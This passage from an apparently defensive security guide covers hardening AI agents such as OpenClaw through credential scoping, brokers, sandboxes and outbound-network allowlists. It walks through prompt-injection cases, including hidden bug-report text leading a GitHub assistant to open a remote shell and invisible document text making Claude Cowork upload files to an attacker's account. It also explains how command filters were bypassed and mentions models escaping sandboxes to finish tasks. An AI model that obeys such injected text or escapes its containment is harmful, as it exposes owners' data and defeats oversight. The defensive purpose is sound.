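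2. From a computer outside the server's network, scan all 65,535 ports on the server. Only the ports that the owner meant to open, such as SSH, should respond. If the server also has an IPv6 address, scan that separately.
3. Turn Tailscale back on. The panel should load and accept the new token, but not the old password.
4. Message the agent from an account that the owner hasn't approved. The agent shouldn't carry out the request.

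Closing an exposed panel doesn't remove anyone who has already got in. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells the owner to stop the gateway first, then set it to loopback and turn off risky chats. The owner should also copy the logs before restarting the server, because OpenClaw keeps them by default in a temporary folder that IMDA warns is cleared on restart.

The next step is to replace every credential that an intruder could have used or read:

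- the gateway's token or password, and any copies saved on other machines
- the logins for chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord
- the keys for the model
- the agent's access to the mailbox and calendar

When replacing credentials, the owner should revoke the old ones and confirm that they no longer work. A change to the gateway's token takes effect immediately, but switching from a password to a token requires a restart.

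An intruder may still have a way back in after the owner changes the credentials. According to Luz's list, a panel user could approve a device, create a scheduled job, install a skill or rewrite the agent's memory. OpenClaw's incident guide covers changes to settings and plugins but doesn't specifically mention devices or scheduled jobs, so the owner should check those too and remove anything unfamiliar. They should also look for unknown senders on the allowlists.

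If an intruder could have run commands, rebuilding the server is safer than searching it, because the intruder could have installed software outside OpenClaw or altered the logs. The owner should also change any password they ever typed into a chat with the agent, since the intruder could have read the saved conversations.

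## Which accounts and credentials should an agent hold?

An agent should have its own accounts where possible. If it must use its owner's accounts, its credentials should permit only a few actions and expire soon. An attacker who takes control of the agent, through a hostile email or an open control panel, can use every account the agent can, so these choices largely determine how much harm the attacker can do.

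### Giving the agent its own accounts

OpenClaw's security guide recommends giving an agent shared by a company team its own machine, operating system user, browser profile and accounts. The same separation makes sense for the assistant on the rented server.

A dedicated system user stops the agent from reading files that belong to the server's other users. It doesn't protect OpenClaw's own files. Besides credentials and conversation records, these can include copies of documents that the agent opened in its sandbox, so a tax return that the owner shared once may still be there months later.

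An agent needs its own browser profile because browsers stay signed in to websites. An agent that uses the owner's everyday profile can open the owner's bank or online shop without a password. OpenClaw gives the agent a separate profile by default, but operators can connect the agent to a running Chrome session, where it can act as the owner on every signed-in site. The guide also suggests turning off browser sync and password managers in the agent's profile. Otherwise, sync could copy the owner's saved passwords into it.

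For chat services that identify people by phone number, such as WhatsApp, the guide suggests giving the agent its own number so that it can't access the owner's private conversations. A separate mailbox does the same for email. The owner can forward the clinic's messages there, by hand or with a filter, without giving the agent access to the rest.

People who want an agent for both work and private life should run two. Auth0's *Securing OpenClaw* recommends a limited "work bot" with different credentials and no access to personal accounts, files or memory. Two agents on one OpenClaw gateway are only partly separate, because any program that can read the gateway's files can read both agents' conversations. Running them under separate system users or on separate machines avoids this.

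### Acting as the owner or for the owner

An agent that logs in with its owner's password impersonates the owner. The service gives it all the owner's rights and records its actions under the owner's name. With delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the owner gives that identity permission to do certain things. The service can then record, for example, that the agent moved an appointment on the owner's behalf. If something goes wrong, the owner can revoke the agent's access and keep their own.

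Misuse is hard to detect when an agent acts under its user's account. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) gives an example from scientific computing centres, where a researcher may belong to several projects. If a prompt injection makes an agent working on one project read another project's data, the account permissions won't flag it, because the researcher is allowed to access both.

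Many email connections fall between impersonation and delegation. The mail service identifies the connected program and can limit what it does, but recipients of the program's messages see only the owner's address.

When several people use one agent, impersonation can also give them one another's access. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The most common failure was a lack of control over who could use the agent. The team found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. The team could misuse those credentials through the agent, and often copy them and use them elsewhere.

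NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested, so its findings don't show how common the problem is. But they confirm that the earlier example of an intern searching the finance manager's mailbox is realistic. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person asking. A sender allowlist can restrict who uses the agent, but matching permissions requires credentials that change with the user.

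### Scopes and short-lived tokens

OAuth, which lets a program use an account without its password, can also limit what the program may do there. A scope is the set of actions that a credential permits. Connecting the assistant to a calendar works roughly like this:

1. The agent's software sends the owner's browser to the calendar service with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The owner signs in there and approves the list. The password goes only to the calendar service.
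3. The service gives the software an access token, which at Google typically lasts an hour. It can also supply a refresh token, which the software uses to get new access tokens without asking the owner again.
4. The software sends the access token with each request. The service checks that it is still valid and that its scope covers the action, so a token for reading events can't delete one.

Scopes are often too broad because the service defines them, not the owner. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending mail, but none that limits reading to messages from the dental clinic. The Gmail scope for writing drafts also permits sending them, so an owner who wants to approve every email before it goes out needs a check other than the scope.

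Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. But a thief can still copy a lot of mail with a token that lasts an hour, and one who also takes the refresh token may keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes it. The refresh token therefore needs the most protection.

In a company, token exchange can tie the agent's access to the person making the request. The agent trades proof of who is asking for a token that works for one service. Suppose the intern asks the company's Slack agent to search for an invoice:

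1. The intern signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies the intern.
2. The software sends this token to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, along with the agent's own credential. It asks for permission to search mail.
3. The server checks both credentials and whether the agent may search mail for the intern.
4. It returns a short-lived token for the mail service. The token names the intern as the user and the agent as the program acting for them.
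5. The agent searches with that token. The mail service lets it search the intern's mailbox but refuses the finance manager's.

The OAuth standard for token exchange also allows a server to issue a token that names only the user. This is impersonation, and nothing in the token shows the mail service that an agent was involved.

Token exchange fails if the agent still has the finance manager's old token in a file. It also doesn't stop prompt injection, because an agent that reads a hostile email for the finance manager legitimately has the manager's access, which the injected instructions can lead it to misuse.

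An agent can also pass work to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) warns that a helper agent may try to use more authority than it received, or may pass its authority to further helpers without reducing it. An agent that can read and change a calendar should give read-only access to a helper that looks for free times.

### Keeping keys away from the model

A credential with narrow permissions is still worth stealing. NVIDIA's testers found credentials in code repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Developers often put keys in environment variables to keep them off the disk. This is reasonable when only the developers' own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands can print the keys.

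Blocking the agent's network connections stopped the testers from sending credentials straight to their own machines, but they could often persuade the model to reveal the credentials in the chat over several messages.

A credential broker is a separate program that keeps a service's key outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without the key, and the broker adds the key and passes the request to the service. A developer writing on DZone tested this with Docker Sandboxes, a product that isolates coding agents. The agent called Anthropic's service dozens of times in five minutes, but a search of its environment variables found no key.

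An agent can still misuse the access it gets through a broker. If a hidden instruction makes the agent forward a month of mail, the broker adds a valid key to that request too. Unless the broker also checks what a request would do, it is another confused deputy. It could, for example, allow calendar changes but refuse to send an email until the owner approves it, a check that Gmail's scopes lack. Even a broker that checks nothing helps somewhat, because a thief can't steal the key and can use the account only while controlling the agent.

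Brokers have bugs as well. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes involving agent kits (packaged configurations). After a developer had approved a harmless kit once, a later update could send the developer's real key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. Brokers should therefore require new approval when an update changes where a key goes.

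Daytona (2026) rents out sandboxes, which are supposed to be isolated. In April it reported another failure, in which its proxy had passed a credential into them. Anyone who stole the credential could have reached the customer's other sandboxes, with all the rights of the account that launched them. Daytona noted that its logs would have shown this as ordinary activity. It fixed the flaw in under five hours by removing the credential at the proxy.

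Companies also have to decide who stores the credentials. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, reports that Anthropic now lets companies run its agents on their own systems and keep the agents' credentials and session history there. Storing credentials inside the company doesn't by itself keep them from the model, so a self-hosted agent may still need a broker.

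### Cloud credentials reached through an agent

On 28 September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published research showing how a small coding mistake can expose a credential, and how the credential's scope determines the damage. The research concerned Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for running agents, which includes a Code Interpreter that runs code in a sandbox.

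A customer can attach an execution role, which is a set of AWS permissions, to the Code Interpreter. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, software inside the sandbox's virtual machine can then fetch temporary credentials for that role. No broker keeps these credentials out of the sandbox.

The flaws were in a helper function that installs packages of Python code. It put the package's name into a shell command without ensuring that the shell would treat it only as a name. An attacker who could influence the name could therefore run other commands. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, describes how AWS fixed the problem in two rounds:

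- The original code refused names containing any of five special characters, but the list was incomplete. In version 1.6.1, AWS replaced it with a rule describing what a valid name looks like.
- BeyondTrust's Sergio Garcia found that the new rule was too loose about the optional part of a package name. In version 1.18.1, AWS tightened the rule and made the shell treat each name as plain text.

The incomplete list resembles OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings, which also missed cases its developers hadn't thought of. The replacement shows that an allowlist can also fail if it allows too much. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the function.

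The sandbox itself was not breached. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that an attacker could steal credentials only if the customer had a vulnerable version, had attached a role, and let outside input reach the function. The role's permissions determined what the attacker could do next. BeyondTrust therefore recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS, and a tightly limited one if it does.

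A thief who uses a stolen role may be hard to spot, because the activity can look like the application's own. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes an alert that fires when an agent's role calls an AWS service it has never used. The alert works best if the role has a narrow job. It would probably miss a thief who only read files from a storage service the agent used every day.

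Default roles can be too broad, and separate agents offer little protection if each one's credentials work on all the others. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports Zenity Labs' finding that AgentCore's default execution role let an agent read, change and delete every other agent in the same AWS account and region. After tricking one public agent into revealing its temporary credentials, the researchers could read the other agents' private conversations and alter their memories.

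### When harmless permissions combine

Agents can also cause harm together when each has a reasonable set of permissions. Suppose a company has a personnel agent that reads staff files and a mail agent that writes to customers. Both use the same shared folder:

1. The personnel agent reads the staff files and saves a salary summary in the folder.
2. The mail agent looks in the folder for material to send to a customer.
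3. It attaches the summary to an email, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction.

The personnel agent can't send email, and the mail agent can't open the staff files. A review of either agent alone would find nothing wrong, but together they can send staff data outside the company.

Some checks detect dangerous combinations of permissions within one agent. In an example policy from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that can read a database loses the right to send external email. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) combines the permissions of an agent's skills and flags ten patterns, including file reading combined with outgoing network access. That pattern would flag many useful agents. Checking one agent at a time would also still miss the shared folder.

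Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, published in July, proposes a static analysis that looks across agents. It examines their permissions before they run and doesn't watch what they do. The company first arranges its resources in a tree of divisions, departments and individual resources, and marks the sensitive ones. The analysis then goes through these steps:

1. It looks for pairs of agents that can affect each other, either because one can write to something the other reads or because they can exchange messages.
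2. For a pair that shares a resource, it measures the distance in the tree between everything the writing agent can write and everything the reading agent can read. It keeps the largest distance.
3. If that distance reaches a threshold set by the company, it draws a link from the writer to the reader. Links can form chains through other agents.
4. It reports linked agents that connect areas the company wants to keep apart, such as staff records and outside email. It also reports links between an agent that can approve access and one that can use it.

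The distance between two different resources is F × 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the smallest part of the tree that contains both (the whole company has depth 0) and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Resources in different divisions are therefore at least 1/2 apart, and those in different departments of the same division are at least 1/8 apart. Parisel's example uses a threshold of 0.21875, the distance between sensitive finance and engineering resources in the same division.

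Suppose the mail agent can also read a sales mailbox, which belongs to a different division from the shared folder. The distance between the folder and the mailbox is at least 1/2, so the analysis links the personnel agent to the mail agent and reports both agents.

The formula can miss a simpler case, though. If the personnel agent can write only to the folder and the mail agent can read only the folder, the analysis measures the distance from the folder to itself, which is zero. It leaves out the staff files that the personnel agent reads and the email that the mail agent sends. Unless the agents can also exchange messages, the analysis draws no link at Parisel's threshold, even though the mail agent can still email out the salary summary. A threshold of zero would catch this, but it would also link every pair in which one agent writes something the other reads, and the company would have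 to authorise each link.

Parisel tested the method on an invented company with ten agents, and it flagged two pairs in which each agent was within its individual limit. The calculation is manageable, since 100 agents with 50 permissions each would require at most about 25 million comparisons. Keeping an accurate list of permissions and resources is probably harder. A flagged pair shows only that data might flow between the agents, because the analysis ignores the timing and order of actions.

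Another approach is to track the data while the agents run. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the folder's new summary would inherit a "sensitive" label from the personnel agent, and the mail agent would inherit the label when it read the file. The labelling software would then block the mail agent's outgoing connections unless an authorised step had removed the sensitive data. This would catch the case the static analysis misses, but only if every file and message passed through that software.

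Blocking every combination would also stop legitimate work. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore count a defence as successful only if it blocks prohibited uses and allows the required ones. In their controlled tests, reviewing the combined output cut the share of prohibited actions that went through from 86.0% to zero, with no loss of authorised work. This result is encouraging, but Surapani and colleagues' review of 89 sources still lists limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems.

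### Password resets and the mailbox

A mailbox often gives access to accounts that the agent was never connected to. Many websites let people reset a password through a link sent by email, so a thief who can read the owner's mailbox can request a reset at an online shop, open the link and choose a new password.

Read-only access to a mailbox is more dangerous than it sounds. A thief with a stolen mailbox token can read a shop's password-reset link directly. A thief who can only manipulate the agent also needs a way to get the link out, such as a chat message or a web request. If the agent can delete mail, the thief may be able to hide the shop's warning that the password has changed.

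Emailed login codes carry the same risk. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test for agents in shared workspaces, includes a program that is presented as a calculation but is written to forward an email containing a one-time code. In a published example, Claude Sonnet 5 read the program, noticed the forwarding and didn't run it. One refusal doesn't show how other models would respond, or whether the same model would refuse again.

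The most dependable remedy is to give the agent a separate mailbox that never receives password resets or login codes. If the agent must read the owner's mailbox, the owner can change the recovery address for important accounts to a mailbox the agent can't open. An authenticator app or a physical security key also helps, but only if the website still requires it after a password reset.

### The assistant's accounts

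The owner of the assistant on the rented server connected everything the quickest way. The table compares the resulting access with what the dental appointment and similar tasks require.

| Account | Access first granted | What a thief could do | Access needed | What a thief could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | The owner's whole mailbox | Read everything, write as the owner and reset other passwords | A separate mailbox that receives selected messages | Read those messages and write as the assistant |
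| Calendar | Full control of every calendar | Read or delete all events and share the calendars with others | Permission to change events in one calendar | Read, alter or delete events in that calendar |
| WhatsApp | The owner's personal account | Read private chats and pose as the owner | An account with its own number | Read the assistant's chats and pose as the assistant |
| Browser | A profile signed in to the owner's accounts | Use those accounts | A profile with no sign-ins | Browse and fill in forms, but not as the owner |
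| Server | An administrator account | Control the whole server | An ordinary account used only by the assistant | Read and change the assistant's own files |
| Model | A key shared with the owner's other projects | Copy the key and run up a large bill | A separate key with a spending limit, held by a broker | Spend up to the limit while controlling the assistant |

The assistant doesn't need an account with the server's hosting company. Anyone who stole that account could delete the server or turn off its external firewall.

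The owner should create and test the new accounts before revoking the old connections. The owner has to revoke each old token at the mail or calendar service. If the owner only deletes it from the assistant's settings, a copy may survive in a backup or a conversation record, and the service will still accept it.

The narrower accounts have drawbacks. The assistant can't search old mail for the date of the last check-up, and it won't see an email from a new dentist until the owner forwards it. The clinic may also refuse to discuss a patient's appointment with an address it doesn't recognise. In that case, the assistant can write the reply for the owner to send.

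## What should an agent be able to run, and which sites should it reach?

An agent should have only the tools its work requires. If it must run commands, they should run in a sandbox that can reach only a short list of sites. OpenClaw's operators can set these limits in three places. The tool policy controls which tools the model can call, the command policy controls which shell commands OpenClaw accepts, and the operating system controls what a running command can access, however the command is written.

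### Which tools the model gets

OpenClaw allows or blocks each tool by name. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a rule that denies a tool overrides any rule that allows it, and an allowlist blocks every tool that isn't on it. If the operator denies the shell tool, no chat command can re-enable it. Controlling tools by name works well when the tools are narrow. An assistant that has a calendar tool and no shell can't run a program, even if an email persuades it to try.

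A tool policy works less well for broad tools, because it doesn't check what a tool does once it is running. An operator who wants a read-only agent might deny the tools for writing and editing files but leave the shell, which can also change files. OpenClaw's documentation tells operators to deny the shell too, unless a sandbox makes the files read-only.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team found that an attacker can still run code through an agent that has no shell if the agent can write files anywhere. Many programs read a settings or start-up file when they open and run the commands in it, so an agent that can change such a file can make another program run commands. The team recommends using the operating system to limit the agent's writes to a workspace from which nothing runs.

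### Why filtering commands by their text fails

Some work does need a shell, and OpenClaw can then check each command before running it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for commands that run directly on the machine:

| Mode | What OpenClaw does with a command |
| --- | --- |
| Deny | Blocks it |
| Allowlist | Runs it only if it is on the list |
| Ask | Runs it if it is on the list, and otherwise asks a person |
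| Auto | Runs it if it is on the list, and otherwise has a reviewer allow it once, refuse it or pass it to a person |
| Full (the default) | Runs it without asking |

An allowlist entry can cover a program at one path and restrict its arguments. For example, it can let Python run only one particular script. But if another entry allows Python without restrictions, OpenClaw falls back on that entry, and the agent can run any script.

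The filter has to predict what a command will do from its text, and the shell offers many ways to write the same action. Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 77 concerned this filter. The researchers examined three flaws that the developers fixed between 22 and 24 February 2026. The developers treated them as separate bugs, but all three came from the assumption that a command's text shows which program will run and with which options:

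- **Line breaks.** The shell can join text on either side of a line break, which may reveal a second command. OpenClaw's filter read the line break as an ordinary character and missed the second command. The filter now rejects any command that uses this kind of line break.
- **Programs that contain other programs.** BusyBox is a single program that can act as many common tools, including a shell. If an operator chose to always allow one of its shell commands, OpenClaw saved its approval for BusyBox itself, so other shell commands could run through it without asking. The developers had to write a new component to identify the tool inside.
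- **Shortened options.** Some programs accept abbreviated names for their options. The filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name but let the abbreviation through, because it permitted options it didn't recognise. It now expands abbreviations first and refuses anything unknown or ambiguous.

A fourth flaw, described in OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p*, affected Macs whose operators had turned on the optional allowlist. The filter checked a program's name but not its location, so an entry that gave only a name also matched a different program with the same name in the folder where the agent was working.

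Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden text won't solve this, because the filter has to interpret a command exactly as the shell will. They also suggest a simpler design, in which OpenClaw starts an approved program directly, without a shell. That would remove the line-break problem, but it wouldn't help with abbreviations, because the program itself interprets those.

A command filter can do little about an approved program that runs other code. Python runs whatever script it receives, a package installer may run code from the package, and a testing tool runs the tests it is given. NVIDIA's team points out that coding agents need these commands every day, so a second model that reviews commands tends to approve them. If an attacker controls the package or the tests, approving the command effectively lets the attacker run anything.

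OpenClaw can be set to require approval when a command contains code for a program such as Python to run. When someone approves a script, OpenClaw also tries to make sure that the file hasn't changed before it runs. The developers call this check "best-effort" because a script can load other files that OpenClaw doesn't track. They recommend command approvals for reducing accidents and sandboxes for stronger protection. This is reasonable, because when a model misreads a request such as "clean up my downloads", the resulting command isn't deliberately disguised.

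### Two company agents that relied on filters and approval

Companies may not build safer agents than a fast-growing open-source project does. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research tried to break into two proprietary agent products and took control of the containers in which both ran, as they report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

The first product helped programmers fix bugs on GitHub. When a project's owner put a special tag on a bug report, the assistant read the report, copied the project's code, and proposed a fix. The testers assumed an attacker who could read the code and file bug reports but not change anything. IBM's team worked faster because they had the assistant's source code, but they thought a determined outsider could have learned much the same by watching its responses.

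The assistant could run only commands on an allowlist, which the developers had compiled from commands that it often used in benchmark tests. They had left out commands they considered dangerous, such as the one that deletes files, and banned certain options of the rest. The attack got past all of this:

1. The attacker files a bug report and hides instructions in its formatting. GitHub's web page doesn't display them, but they remain in the raw text.
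2. The project's owner reads the visible report, sees nothing wrong, and adds the tag.
3. The assistant reads the raw text and runs a permitted command. Two of the permitted programs, one for finding files and one for editing text, have little-known features that start other programs.
4. The new program connects from the assistant's container to the attacker's server, which lets the attacker type commands into the container.
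5. From there, the attacker can reach internal cloud storage that holds copies of other projects using the assistant.

The testers carried this out in an isolated copy of the system, so no customer's code was at risk. They also found a less direct attack, in which a false error message in a bug report could influence the fix the assistant recommended. The assistant often treated such messages as true even when they didn't match the code. Failed attempts produced detailed replies, and anyone could practise on their own project before attacking someone else's.

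In the second product, which let customers design chatbots and give them tools, the attacker was an ordinary customer. One tool ran Python code written by the model. When the testers asked for code that would connect the container to their own server, the model recognised it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Another tool ran code supplied by the customer and had a debugging page that bypassed the model. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some files remained in storage after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

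IBM's team then asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers regarded the tag as the owner's consent to anything the agent did. But the owner had approved only the text they could see and could not have known that the assistant would run a command.

The developers also relied on matching patterns in commands. The code missed the features that start other programs, and it didn't check its list of forbidden commands when a command matched the allowlist, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

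The third assumption was that the existing cloud systems were secure enough, because they had safely hosted other applications. Those applications did a fixed set of things, while an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring software was designed to notice suspicious activity from outside, so it didn't flag the attack's commands, which came from a trusted internal service.

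Two tests are too few to show how common these failures are, and IBM's team doesn't name the products or report whether their owners fixed them. Still, the command filter failed for much the same reason as OpenClaw's, even though different programmers wrote it. The attack on the GitHub assistant would also have been much less serious if the container had been unable to connect to an outside server or to other customers' code.

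### What the operating system permits

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A sandbox uses the kernel to block some of these requests. An attacker's command to read a file outside the sandbox therefore fails however it is written, even if an approved program starts another program to read the file.

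Sandboxes differ in how much they enclose. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options for Claude Code, its programming agent. The built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools and any MCP servers on the machine run outside it. A container can enclose the whole agent but shares the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw might let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and provides the strongest separation of the three. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and a lighter sandbox for Claude Code on a user's computer.

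Containment is useful even if nobody attacks the agent. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

OpenClaw usually builds its sandbox with Docker. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, a command in the sandbox has no network connection, can't change the container's system files, and has none of the administrator privileges that Linux can grant separately. But if an operator writes careful Docker settings and forgets to turn the sandbox on, commands run directly on the machine. OpenClaw's security audit checks for this mistake.

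Operators can also limit which system calls a sandbox may make. An ordinary command needs to open files, for example, but not to load new code into the kernel. Blocking unneeded calls leaves an attacker fewer kernel flaws to try. Docker applies a set of these limits by default, but an operator can turn them off.

#### Folders and connections that cross the boundary

A sandboxed agent usually needs some of its owner's files to do useful work, and mounting a folder makes that folder available inside the container. If the owner mounts their whole home folder and allows open networking, a command can read a tax return and send it to a stranger without escaping the container. The container still protects the machine's system files, but most people care more about protecting their tax records.

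OpenClaw makes a mounted folder writable unless the operator marks it read-only. A writable folder can provide a way out of the sandbox, because a command inside can alter project code or settings that the owner later opens or runs outside.

The most dangerous thing to mount is Docker's control socket, which programs use to send instructions to Docker. A command that can use the socket can start a new container with access to the entire machine.

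Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 advisories about OpenClaw's container boundary, two rated critical and 14 high. In the case they studied most closely, OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them. A malicious plugin, or an agent able to change the settings, could have mounted the control socket, joined the container to the host's network, or turned off the limits on system calls.

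The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. The researchers take this as evidence that OpenClaw had never enforced the isolation itself and had relied on Docker's defaults. The new code blocked the mounting of any folder on a list of sensitive folders, or any parent folder containing one. People writing such a list can't know which of the owner's own folders are private. OpenClaw now also checks mounted folders against a set of permitted locations, although operators can override this.

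Another advisory concerned the sandboxed web browser. OpenClaw let the owner watch the browser's screen remotely, and anyone who could reach that connection could use it without a password. OpenClaw now requires a password by default. The browser runs in its own container and needs a network connection, so cutting off the network for shell commands doesn't cut it off for the browser.

### Refusing outgoing connections by default

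An agent that reads its owner's mail has to contact the mail service, so the system as a whole needs some network access. It can still refuse all connections except those to named destinations. This makes it harder to send stolen data out and prevents the kind of connection that gave IBM's testers control of the containers.

When NVIDIA's team tested systems with tight network limits, the testers had to do everything by persuading the agent. This was slower and less reliable because they had to start again whenever the agent began refusing their requests.

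NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw and some other agents inside a sandbox with limits of this kind. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes what happens when an agent tries to contact a site that isn't on the list:

1. OpenShell, the software that runs the sandbox, blocks the connection and records the attempt.
2. The operator sees the site's address, the port, and the program that tried to connect.
3. The operator approves or denies the request.
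4. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the site to the sandbox's list.

A site's approval can outlast the task it was given for. Rebuilding or copying a sandbox keeps its current list of approved sites, so a site the owner approved in March for one dental form may still be on the list in December. An operator should remove the site when the task is done.

NemoClaw can also limit how the agent uses a permitted site. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes a rule that lets only Git, a program for managing code, connect to GitHub. OpenShell identifies the program by its location and contents, so another program can't connect by using the same name. A rule can also let an agent fetch pages from a site but not send or delete anything. To enforce that, OpenShell has to inspect each web request, which it doesn't do for every site. Without inspection, it checks only the destination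 and the program, so the agent can send any data.

During setup, the operator chooses one of four policy tiers:

| Tier | What it adds to the basic list |
| --- | --- |
| Restricted | Nothing by default |
| Balanced (the default) | Sites for installing software and downloading models, and web search |
| Open | Messaging, email, and many other services |
| Personal | Almost any address, on the two ports that websites normally use |

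The "Personal" tier lets every program in the sandbox send data to almost any site without asking, and to other devices on a home or office network. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted work with trusted data, which rules out an assistant that reads email from strangers. Someone setting up a personal assistant could easily choose this tier because of its name. The Balanced tier also carries some risk, since packages an agent installs from permitted sites can contain malicious code.

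### How data leaves through a permitted site

A list of permitted sites prevents data theft only if an attacker can't receive data through any of them. NVIDIA warns that any site on the list could be used to send data out. Many trusted services let anyone open an account and upload files, so an agent may be able to upload to an attacker's account as easily as to its owner's.

Claude Cowork had this problem when Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026. The agent runs commands in a virtual machine that blocks most of the internet but has to allow Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the release, demonstrated the following attack:

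1. A user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user also uploads a document found online. It appears to contain instructions for analysing property files, but it includes more text that is too small and pale to see.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder. The hidden text directs the agent to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file-storage service, using a key that belongs to the attacker.
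4. The virtual machine permits the connection because it goes to Anthropic. The file arrives in the attacker's account, and nobody has had to approve anything.

PromptArmor tested with files it had prepared and reported no real thefts. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the larger Claude Opus 4.5 also complied in a similar test with customer records. Newer models may well resist the hidden text more often, but the network rule would still have let the upload through whenever a model obeyed that text.

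Anthropic had known about this route for months. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in Claude's chat product, and the flaw was still there when Cowork came out. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the company first closed the report, then confirmed on 30 October 2025 that it should not have.

The virtual machine worked as intended, and the agent never escaped from it. The mistake was treating an approved address as if it had only one use. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic has since added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the key issued for that session. A request with an attacker's key now fails even when it goes to a permitted site.

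The same approach would help with other services that accept uploads, such as code-hosting sites and cloud storage. The proxy has to check which account a request uses as well as where it is going. Even then, the owner's own account can pass data to strangers on some services, most obviously email.

### Limits for the assistant

The dental assistant doesn't need a shell. Moving an appointment and telling the clinic about it takes a calendar tool, a mail tool and a way to message the owner. The owner could start from OpenClaw's hardened configuration, which gives the agent tools for messaging and denies it the ones for running commands, handling files and scheduling jobs, and then add the calendar and mail tools. For the network, NemoClaw's Restricted tier is the closest fit. The resulting policy might look like this:

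| Layer | Rule | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Calendar, mail and messages only | Nothing else is necessary for appointments |
| Commands | Deny | Still blocks commands if somebody restores the shell tool by mistake |
| Sandbox | On for every session, with no network and no mounted folders | The owner's own chat is where the assistant is most likely to read a hostile email |
| Outgoing connections | The model, mail, calendar and WhatsApp services | The assistant has no other sites to contact |

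The sandbox rule is stricter than the runbook's starting point, which exempts the main session. That exemption is useful for an owner who wants to run commands on the server from a trusted chat, but the assistant's owner does not need it.

NemoClaw's basic list includes some sites that the agent doesn't need. One is ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, where the agent may both send and fetch data. The operator can remove it, but NVIDIA doesn't support features that depend on removed sites.

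These rules would stop only some versions of the hostile email from the supposed clinic. If the hidden instruction is to run a program that copies files, the assistant has no tool for running it. If the instruction is to post the owner's mail to a web address, the assistant has no web tool and the address isn't on the list. But if the instruction is to forward the mail to a stranger, none of these rules stops it, because forwarding uses a permitted tool and a permitted site.

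The owner therefore also needs to limit recipients, for example with a credential broker that holds email to new addresses for approval. The broker should check the Cc and Bcc fields too, since a stranger listed there also receives the email.

Later, the clinic might send a form that the assistant can fill in only by running a program. The owner could then allow shell commands in the sandbox but not on the server. They should mount only two folders, a read-only one containing the blank form and an empty one for the finished copy. They should also leave the sandbox's network off and disable OpenClaw's "elevated" option, which runs a command outside the sandbox. With those limits, a trick that goes unnoticed in the command's text could spoil the form but couldn't send it anywhere directly. The assistant could still email the finished copy, so the owner must keep the limit on recipients.

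Eykholt and colleagues warn that OpenClaw's rules can be hard to get right, because an operator can set them for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and some override others. An audit may also miss a rule that is valid but doesn't do what the owner intended. The command "openclaw sandbox explain" displays the rules in force for a session. The owner should run it after each change, then ask the assistant to open a web page from inside the sandbox and check that the attempt fails.

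## Who decides which permissions a task needs?

The dental assistant's owner could write its limits by hand because the assistant had only one job. An assistant that accepts any request needs different permissions for each request. Separate software can work out those permissions from the request, the agent's own model can choose the least powerful tool that can do the task, or the user can approve actions as they arise. The most promising results come from software that sets the rules and asks the user only when a task needs more than the rules allow.

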